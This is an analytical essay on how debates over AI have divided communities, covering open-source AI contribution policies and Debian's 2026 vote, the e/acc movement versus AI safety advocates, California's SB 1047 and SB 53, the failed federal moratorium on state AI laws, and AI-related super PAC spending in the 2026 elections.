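Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories (stores of code) on the website GitHub, plus 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9 per cent (42 policies) forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. Two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and almost half require contributors to disclose that they used AI.

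Hora and colleagues think a few well-known disputes have given people the impression that open source is turning against AI. Their case is stronger than it looks from the 14.9 per cent, because most projects have no AI policy at all. The 42 bans amount to about 2 per cent of the projects and organisations they examined. Some of the others may also reject AI code but haven't thought it worth announcing a rule.

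It is harder to tell whether the rules are getting looser. In May, Hora and Robbes (2026) found in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* that 78 per cent of 118 policies allowed AI, and the September paper treats the rise to 83.3 per cent as a sign that projects aren't becoming stricter. But the May study set apart policies that "discourage" AI, while the September study set apart those that forbid it, a narrower category. The share of policies that "welcome" or "encourage" AI also fell from 51 to 7 per cent between the two studies, which is far more likely to reflect a new definition than a collapse in enthusiasm.

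The rules for conversation are stricter than the rules for code. More than a quarter of the 281 policies ban AI-written comments, discussions or reviews. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) names several projects, including NumPy and Matplotlib, that accept AI-written code if contributors disclose it but reject AI-written bug reports. Maintainers can test code, but a report of an imaginary bug looks just like a real one until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it. This suggests that these projects treat bug reports differently to save maintainers' time, not simply because they dislike AI.

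The programming language Rust has a typical conditional rule on language models. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that five Rust teams adopted it for the project's main repository and that it isn't an official stance on the technology. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows their use "when done with care" and states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a developer who sympathised with overworked reviewers still complained that the rule created "a presumption of inferiority" around AI-assisted work.

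### Which bans would better tools lift?

Robles and German collected policies from 209 projects and looked at why 42 of them prohibit AI. Most of the 42 gave several reasons. Maintainers' workload was a reason in 81 per cent of the bans, poor code in 79 per cent, copyright in 57 per cent and ethics in 19 per cent. They then sorted the projects by main reason.

| Main reason for the ban | Projects | What might lift it |
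|---|---|---|
| Quality and workload | 18 | Better code, if maintainers can cope with the volume |
| Copyright | 16 | Clearer law, or tools trained only on suitably licensed code |
| Ethics | 8 | Different conduct by AI companies |

Better tools alone would therefore not remove the main reason for 24 of the 42 bans. The sample can't show how common each reason is in open source generally, because half of it comes from a list that someone compiled to document the debate. Bans are also hard to distinguish from strict conditions. For example, Robles and German quote the media server project Jellyfin to illustrate the case for bans, but elsewhere they count it among the projects that accept disclosed AI code.

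Workload is the least predictable of the reasons. Suppose a project's maintainers can review 40 changes a month. Before AI, they receive 40, half of them good, and accept 20. With AI, they receive 200, but only a tenth are good, so they accept about 4 of the 40 they review. If better tools made four-fifths of the changes good, they would accept about 32, more than before AI, but 160 changes a month would still go unread.

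Better AI coding tools would benefit a project that only wants good code, but might not benefit one that wants new maintainers. The programming language Zig's project bans AI contributions completely. Its makers regard reviewing a beginner's first change as an investment in someone who may later help run the project. As AI improves, they can learn less about a contributor from a good first change.

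The ethical objections concern how companies obtained their training data, how they treat the workers who label it, and how much energy and water they use. A more capable model would not resolve any of these objections, but that doesn't make them tribal, because they would remain even if everyone in the dispute got on well.

### Debian puts it to a vote

The volunteers who develop Debian, a free operating system, settle major disputes by ballot. In February 2026 one of them, Lucas Nussbaum, circulated a draft proposal to allow AI-assisted contributions. Another member objected on the mailing list, in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), that AI companies were behaving unethically and trying to "make us all complicit". Nussbaum suggested that members agree to disagree about AI in general and work out how to cooperate anyway. Later in the thread, Sean Whitton, who went on to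 back a restrictive proposal, agreed that it was time to try. The debate then mostly subsided without a decision, according to *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*.

It resumed in July, and Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight proposals. The strictest, which needed a three-to-one majority, would have written a ban into the project's Social Contract, its statement of principles. Voters ranked the options, including "None of the above". Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) gives the counts for 425 ballots.

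| Proposal | Ranked above "None of the above" | Ranked below it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible use of generative AI | 281 | 126 |
| A cautious approach | 276 | 133 |
| Allow with conditions | 267 | 139 |
| Accept for Debian-specific work | 259 | 146 |
| Avoid: climate destruction is a deal breaker | 225 | 176 |
| Debian is created by humans | 213 | 192 |
| Reject as far as practical | 176 | 230 |
| Ban through the Social Contract | 144 | 257 |

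The winning option, "Responsible use", neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and Debian encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. Voters preferred this option to the ban by 287 votes to 115.

The camps in the vote overlapped. Since 281 and 225 add up to 81 more than the number of ballots, at least 81 people found both the winning statement and the one about climate destruction acceptable. Pierre-Elliott Bécue seconded the ban and also wrote the proposal to accept AI in Debian-specific work, though members sometimes second a proposal only to get it on the ballot. The proposal to allow AI with conditions raised many of the same concerns as the ban, including quality, legal status, the environment and the conduct of AI companies. Stefano Zacchiroli, who co-wrote the study of 281 policies, seconded that proposal.

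In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) was glad that the ballot was secret because members might otherwise have been scared. The moderate result fits the idea that people exaggerate in public to show loyalty, but a mailing list can also sound more extreme than its members simply because people with strong views write more messages.

Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded the ban, left Debian after the vote. It's FOSS (2026) quotes him as saying that a neutral stance "when faced with fascism" was "active collaboration". A resignation like that attracts more attention than hundreds of people ranking a compromise first or second. The arguments in project policies are also mostly objections, because projects that prohibit AI usually give their reasons, while Robles and German found no such justification in policies that simply permit it.

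But moderate rules don't prove that programmers like one another. Bécue's proposal described a ban as "counter-productive and unenforceable", and a maintainer who loathes AI could support a permissive rule for that reason alone. The Stack Overflow questions were about the tools, not about colleagues who use them or refuse to. Programmers could be growing more hostile to one another while following much the same rules, and none of these studies would have detected it.

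## A split across one industry: accelerationists and safety advocates

Programmers mostly settled on moderate rules for AI tools. Technology founders and investors split more sharply, over whether AI development should slow down at all.

Technologists have usually championed new inventions while outsiders worried about them. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova points out that AI broke this pattern in 2023, when some of the people building it signed public warnings about it. Other technologists found the warnings timid and disheartening, and effective accelerationism, or e/acc, gave them a side to join.

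### A movement that knew what it was against

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, and later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism. Most people in technology heard of e/acc only in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The New Atlantis remarks that e/acc's followers weren't entirely sure what they supported, but knew that they opposed AI safety and effective altruism.

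Many early supporters of e/acc didn't work on AI. Asparouhova traces their enthusiasm to the years after the 2016 election, when the public turned against technology companies and many people in the industry lost their sense of purpose. E/acc's message was that they should be proud of building things again. Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, several company founders and many ordinary users added "e/acc" to their Twitter names or profiles.

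Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a joke that such labels were "pronouns for tech people". The media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot said they appealed to people as a way to present themselves as doing something good and having a common enemy. Adopting a label takes no effort, so it is weak evidence of how firmly someone holds a view, but it makes allies easy to find. Anyone on Twitter could search for fellow accelerationists, whereas Tajfel's schoolboys never learned who else was in their group.

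In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that month (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said he had invented Jezos as a character who made Verdon's own thoughts "a bit more extreme". Over time the two identities merged.

He also said that e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that the two sides could eventually talk and find the best position, which he expected to be somewhere in the middle. He thought he would have supported AI safety work if nobody had been doing it, so he was choosing his public position partly to offset other people's.

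Exaggerating demands to influence policy can drive people apart even when they hardly disagree. Suppose two lobbyists rate how strict a law should be, from 0 to 10. One wants 4, the other wants 6, and the government will take the average of what they ask for. If both are honest, it chooses 5. The first can get 4 by asking for 2, the second can then get 6 by asking for 10, and the first will respond by asking for 0. The government again chooses 5, but the lobbyists are now ten points apart in public instead of two. Their followers, who hear only the public demands, may come to believe them.

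### From entropy to values

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) bases the movement's philosophy on a theory by the physicist Jeremy England. Living things take in concentrated energy, such as food or sunlight, and give it off as heat, which increases entropy (roughly, disorder). England's theory describes conditions in which matter tends to arrange itself in ways that take in and give off energy like this.

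Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours whatever captures and uses the most energy. They think this explains why life appeared, then intelligence, which is better at finding energy, and then companies and markets, which they regard as larger organisms. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process. They have no particular loyalty to biological life, and expect intelligence to need other kinds of bodies to reach the stars.

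The physics begins with a formula that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. If a process releases heat that adds an amount of entropy Δ*S* to its surroundings, measured in suitable units, then:

probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^Δ*S*

When Δ*S* is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The formula explains why billiard balls that have rolled to a stop never start moving again by themselves. But it compares a process only with its own reverse, so it can't show that the more wasteful of two different processes is more likely.

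England extended the formula to compare two possible outcomes. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on LessWrong, finds no error in his derivation but shows how little it supports e/acc. The heat an outcome releases is only one of four terms in England's equation. Two of the others favour outcomes that are close to thermal equilibrium, as dead things are, or that are easy to reverse. Mercury absorbs and gives off about as much solar energy as the Earth does, but has no life. The equation also applies only to systems driven by useful energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing drives the universe as a whole. If the aim were simply to produce entropy, people should throw everything into a black hole. England himself was cautious, writing in a 2015 passage quoted by a reader under the critique that his theory should by then seem "too simple an idea to be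 true".

Even a perfect theory of what is likely wouldn't show what is good. To conclude that people should speed up growth, e/acc must also assume that they ought to want what physics makes likely. A large share of infants used to die of natural causes, and nobody thinks that was a reason to let them die. Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it, but gravity acts without a movement to promote it. If people can choose how fast civilisation grows, they need a reason to prefer fast growth.

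Verdon gave Lex Fridman two such reasons. He said that energy use is an objective measure of progress that is hard to cheat. That makes it convenient to measure but doesn't show that it is worth having. He also said that people cooperate more when there is more to share, which is a sensible argument for growth but doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

The best argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is that regulators work from simple models of a society too complicated to predict, while competing companies can try many things and keep what works. This is a good reason to allow experiments whose failures people can survive and learn from, but safety advocates fear a failure that nobody would survive.

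### Andreessen's enemies

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 brought a similar outlook to a much larger audience. Andreessen began by claiming that "We are being lied to" about technology's effects on jobs, health and the environment. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that blocking it was therefore "a form of murder". 404 Media used the phrase in its headline, *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*.

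The argument depends on how dangerous AI is. If AI would save a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Andreessen considers the danger imaginary, so he sees no benefit in delay. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could accept the same arithmetic and favour delay.

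The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen said were bad ideas, not bad people. But the list includes "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", which are also the names of departments where people work. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he would have had a powerful argument without the list. It was a mistake if he wanted to win over doubters, though the research on hostile posts suggests it was useful for rallying people who already agreed with him.

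The list presents AI safety, AI ethics and environmentalism as parts of one campaign against technology. Like the TESCREAL label, which groups safety advocates with accelerationists, it puts together rivals who strongly dislike each other.

### Buterin looks for a middle

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but thought AI was fundamentally different and needed special care. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. The aim is to develop technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, faster than those that make attacks easier.

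Unchained reports that Buterin complained that both sides had too many plans that would give a few people "extreme and opaque power". Neither side treated him as an enemy. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* called his essay more nuanced than the manifesto, and Verdon described d/acc as one of the more serious offshoots of e/acc.

People who agree on building defences must still decide what to do if AI becomes dangerous before those defences are ready. In January 2025 Buterin proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also wanted the ability to impose a "soft pause" through the hardware in an emergency where liability wasn't enough. The pause could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). That would have been far more drastic than the bill that had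 just divided California's AI industry.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The final version applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Probably no model on the market had yet crossed both thresholds.

Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. If a company had broken the law and serious harm had followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

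The rules for modified models explain much of the opposition from open-source developers. Suppose Meta published a covered model and a start-up adapted it using fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that the adapted version didn't cause a critical harm. The start-up would have taken over the duties of a developer only if it had used more computing power than that and spent more than $10 million on it. A company that has let the public download its model can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers.

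The opponents were an alliance, and they gave different reasons.

| Opponents | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Meta and open-source developers | Nobody can control what others do with a published model |
| a16z and Y Combinator | Start-ups would suffer if legal risk stopped companies from publishing models |
| Academics such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng | The law should regulate harmful uses, and universities need open models |
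| OpenAI | The federal government should set the rules, not individual states |

It is hard to tell how far those on this list acted from belief and how far from self-interest. Li worried about her students' access to models, and she also ran a start-up backed by a16z. Meta would have faced new legal risks, but it had argued for open models long before the bill. The bill's thresholds exempted nearly all start-ups, so the investors' argument relied on a prediction about how larger companies would react.

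Self-interest doesn't fully explain who supported the bill either. Hinton, Bengio and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies backed it, as did Elon Musk, although it was likely to cover his company xAI. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them in August. He dropped a planned regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta and a16z remained opposed.

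The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. Open-source advocates had asked for rules about uses, but most didn't want the state to regulate small models as well.

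Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend something better. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue above $500 million |
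| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI and Meta responded fairly warmly after Newsom signed it, though a16z still objected to state-by-state regulation. Companies mostly fought the bill that could have cost them a lot and accepted the one that required them to publish information several already published. This is consistent with companies protecting their interests, but people with honest doubts about strict rules would also have found SB 53 easier to accept.

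### Did safety advocates provoke the backlash?

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought safety advocates had brought some of the opposition on themselves. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a 2024 post, he calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" because its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire and fund people who share their fears, and try to keep some research and models from being published. He doesn't mean that they are selfish, but outsiders can't see their motives, and a selfish group would do much the same things.

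Ngo argues that the world has strong defences against people who seem to want power, and that these defences work even when those people have good arguments. His examples include the accelerationist movement, hostile journalism and criticism from AI ethics researchers. He also describes a vicious circle in which people who feel responsible for making AI go well try to control others, meet resistance, become more worried and try to gain even more control. He advises safety advocates to inform the public, prevent any group from gaining too much power and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already fear AI.

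Accelerationists talk the way Ngo's theory predicts. Verdon told Fridman that safety was "the perfect cover for centralization of power" and that effective altruists were controlling OpenAI's board. By then, most of the directors who had dismissed Altman were gone. Buterin, who shared much of the safety camp's fear of AI, also objected to concentrated power. But the theory explains e/acc's growth better than its origin, because the movement existed before the pause letter and most of the safety camp's campaigns for new laws.

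A similar process may have worked in the other direction. In March 2023 the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out", and said they were causing people at nonprofits to push for regulation. The founders insisted they supported work on making AI reliable, but one of them, bayeslord, added, "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose."

A later reviewer, writing under Ngo's post, rates its practical value at zero. The reviewer accepts its facts but thinks that American politics would have polarised AI safety anyway once many voters cared about it. Parties there have already sorted people by so many other identities that a new issue soon acquires two sides. On this view, safety advocates need publicity to get laws passed, and that publicity will bring polarisation however modestly they behave. A simpler reply to Ngo is that companies organise against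 any rule that would cost them money.

Colorado offers some evidence for that reply. In May 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Nobody could plausibly blame effective altruists for a law about discrimination, yet technology companies lobbied against it, and in 2025 legislators postponed it before it could take effect. The changes to SB 1047 also offer some support. Dropping the new regulator made the bill look less like a bid for power, but its main opponents didn't change their minds, which they may have made up months earlier.

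An experiment could separate the two explanations better. Researchers could show technology workers and investors the same bill, telling some that it came from an AI safety group funded by billionaires and others that it came from a consumer organisation. They could also vary how much the bill would cost companies. If Ngo is right, the sponsor should affect support for the bill even when the cost stays the same. If opponents are mainly protecting their money, the cost should affect support much more than the sponsor does, especially among people who own shares in AI companies. Both explanations could also be true, with investors paying for the campaign and other people joining it because they distrust the sponsors.

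### From e/acc to the tech right

E/acc did not start out as a right-wing movement. An informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites found its supporters split about evenly between left and right. Verdon told Fridman that the real division was "up versus down". But he had already noticed that people who wanted more regulation and a stronger government were siding with the doomers.

In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump. They complained about the Biden administration's approach to cryptocurrency, start-ups and AI, and about a proposed tax on gains investors had not yet cashed in. After Trump won, some founders and investors connected the result with e/acc's principles, and David Sacks took charge of White House AI policy. In this example of sorting, a view that people on both sides of politics had held became linked to one party without anyone having to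 change their mind about AI.

Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, calls both effective altruism and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's old impulses. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and cryptocurrency, and Verdon's company, Extropic, had raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware. Self-interest explains their politics better than thermodynamics does, since they could have wanted the same tax and regulatory policies without knowing Jeremy England's work.

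Financial interest doesn't explain the many e/acc supporters who owned no part of an AI company. They got companionship, jokes and a flattering picture of themselves as builders, and they gave the investors' position a popular following that money alone might not have bought. If the investors had cared most about the e/acc label, one might have expected their demands to fade as people dropped it, unless the investors had replaced it with allegiance to a political party.

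## A split in national politics: alliances over AI regulation in the United States

The investors and founders who backed Donald Trump in 2024 gained allies in the White House and a party with majorities in both houses of Congress. One of their main demands was that states stop regulating AI. They lost the first big vote on it, largely because others in Trump's coalition turned against them.

### The moratorium

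Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a pause on state AI regulation in 2024. House Republicans put a version into Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but few people noticed it. Transformer reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she would have voted against it if she had known about the provision.

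Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies couldn't cope with fifty sets of rules and that China would gain from the confusion. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) names Microsoft and Meta among the companies that made the moratorium their top priority.

The Senate turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states would have had to choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving certain federal broadband funds. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that an early version applied to $500 million in new funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who led the opposition, claimed that wording from late June still put $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

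Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium in the Senate, then reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The moratorium would last five years and spare some state laws, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to the privacy association IAPP, 130 organisations warned in a letter that this condition could still block state laws on children's safety, and Blackburn abandoned the deal when Cruz wouldn't remove it. Transformer gives more weight to the outrage of Steve Bannon and others who contacted her office. Blackburn and Cantwell proposed deleting the whole provision, and early on 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

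The vote count makes the opposition look more unanimous than it was. According to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), the White House and the leaders of both houses had initially backed the provision. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed it, four Republicans were enough to delete it, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were against it. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record defending it.

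### Why left and right opposed it together

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists opponents from the far-right House Freedom Caucus to more than 140 civil society groups. They were an alliance because some of them worked together. Two weeks before the vote, Cantwell and Blackburn held a joint discussion with their states' attorneys general.

Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws had different reasons. Cantwell wanted to protect state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator and former teacher in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI and didn't want Congress to undo it. Seventeen Republican governors praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' powers. Anthropic objected that the moratorium offered no federal rules to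 replace the state ones.

Some of this opposition was self-interested, since governors and attorneys general were defending their own authority, but Bannon had no state law to protect. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show to attack an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech, and told AP he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Many conservatives still resented technology companies for what they saw as suppressing speech during the Covid-19 pandemic. Thierer, whose idea had just failed, thought this hostility decided the outcome.

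Supporters of the moratorium had appealed to party loyalty. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China. The appeal failed because many Republicans disliked the technology companies as much as they disliked California. As balance theory predicts, mutually hostile groups united against a common enemy, but only on this question.

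After Blackburn changed sides, IAPP reported that committee leaders were frustrated with her and that her own bills on children's safety and digital fakes had become much less likely to pass. This looks like punishment for disloyalty, although leaders may also have doubted that she would keep another deal.

### The executive order

Supporters tried again in November 2025, this time through a defence spending bill. UnHerd (2025) describes the same unusual coalition opposing them, from progressive Democrats to Bannon. After Congress rejected the idea twice, the White House turned to executive action, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025).

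Trump signed the order on 11 December. A president can't repeal state laws, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out ways to pressure the states. Trump told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. States with laws on the list would lose some broadband money, and agencies could make other grants conditional on a promise not to enforce such laws. The Senate had deleted a similar condition in July.

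The order claims that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. That law is one of the clearest successes for the AI ethics camp.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions addressed several of the objections that had united conservatives in July. However, they apply only to the proposed federal law, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law.

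### The tech right against the populists

The prospect of an order stirred up right-wing podcasters who rarely criticise Trump, according to an article on the website of the Institute for Family Studies, itself one of the populists' institutions. In January 2026 Bannon called the argument over AI "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*). Mitchell, a White House correspondent, told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention and that three of them had united against the accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

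Transformer notes that Musk and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already clashed with the populists over visas for skilled foreign workers, many of whom work for technology companies. A Republican's view of those visas might therefore have helped to predict their view of the moratorium. This sorting within the party gave each side another reason to distrust what the other said about AI.

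Their beliefs differ too. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". This religious objection doesn't depend on who runs the AI companies, so it would remain even if the populists came to like Sacks.

The populists also suspected Sacks of acting out of self-interest. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he helped shape the December order while keeping hundreds of technology investments, and that critics thought his ethics waivers let him act as he pleased. His holdings don't prove that his advice was insincere, because he had made his career as a technology investor and might well have held the same opinions without the investments.

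In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that most people in the White House still wanted light regulation. A few days later, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, according to Fortune (2026).

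In September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December there were still no new laws. The populists had helped block a moratorium, but they couldn't make the president regulate.

### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control over its regulators, but Sacks uses the term for a company that asks for rules it can afford and its smaller rivals can't.

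A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that he preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

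The exemption is a much better answer than the point about customers. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend a fifth of it on the audit, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend only 0.02 per cent. With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing, and the smallest company covered pays at most 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The point about customers is weaker because Anthropic could sell to thousands of start-ups and still benefit from a law that stopped a few others from training rival models.

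In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture, Fortune (2026) reports. Baker's account fit Sacks's existing view of Amodei.

In October, Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he objected that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as "frontier". SB 53 set the threshold ten times higher. His prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley had some basis, because a fixed threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could deal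 with this by raising the threshold over time or adding a revenue exemption.

After Amodei published his proposals for federal legislation in November, Sacks argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs because each sold a single family of models, but that businesses with many small custom models could not. A bank that had adapted fifty small models would have revenue far above $500 million, so an exemption based on revenue wouldn't help it, but one based on computing power would. VandeHei and Allen note, however, that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts more small models would do less about that danger.

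Microsoft and Meta lobbied to stop the states from making safety rules, which counts against the charge that such rules mainly protect large companies. The charge may still fit Anthropic, whose reputation for caution could make strict rules easier for it to meet. Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of Amodei's plan but wants nearly the opposite policy, because he thinks that a race between "unencumbered" companies is the worst option and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself.

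Sacks accepts some constraints on AI companies. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of a system in which the government approves models. Liability costs a careful start-up little, which is consistent with his concern for small companies, but people can sue only after the harm has happened. That is enough for someone who thinks the fear of AI is "becoming a panic", as Sacks told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), but not for someone who expects the harm to be irreversible.

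### Leading the Future and Public First

Both sides also paid to influence the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with the candidates they support.

Leading the Future, the tech right's network, started in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the network followed the example of a cryptocurrency super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates of either party and punish hostile ones. Public First started months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic is Public First's best-known backer, but it gave its money to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million.

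The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. One candidate, Alex Bores, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42 per cent of their primary spending. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him, a total of at least $23.1 million. The higher figure may include spending by smaller groups allied with Public First.

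Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had therefore shown other politicians that it could hurt them politically if they regulated AI, but it hadn't kept a supporter of regulation out of the seat.

By October the Leading the Future network was in trouble. It received no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An aide to Ron Conway, one of its major donors, said Conway regretted giving, and Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, some of whom were donating to the other side. Hashim and Irwin also report that the network spent $200,000 on a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

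### Why the totals differ

| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | The two main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | Federal election spending by AI-focused super PACs, reported by 6 November | $72.3 million |
| Stan, from Molly White's tracker | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |

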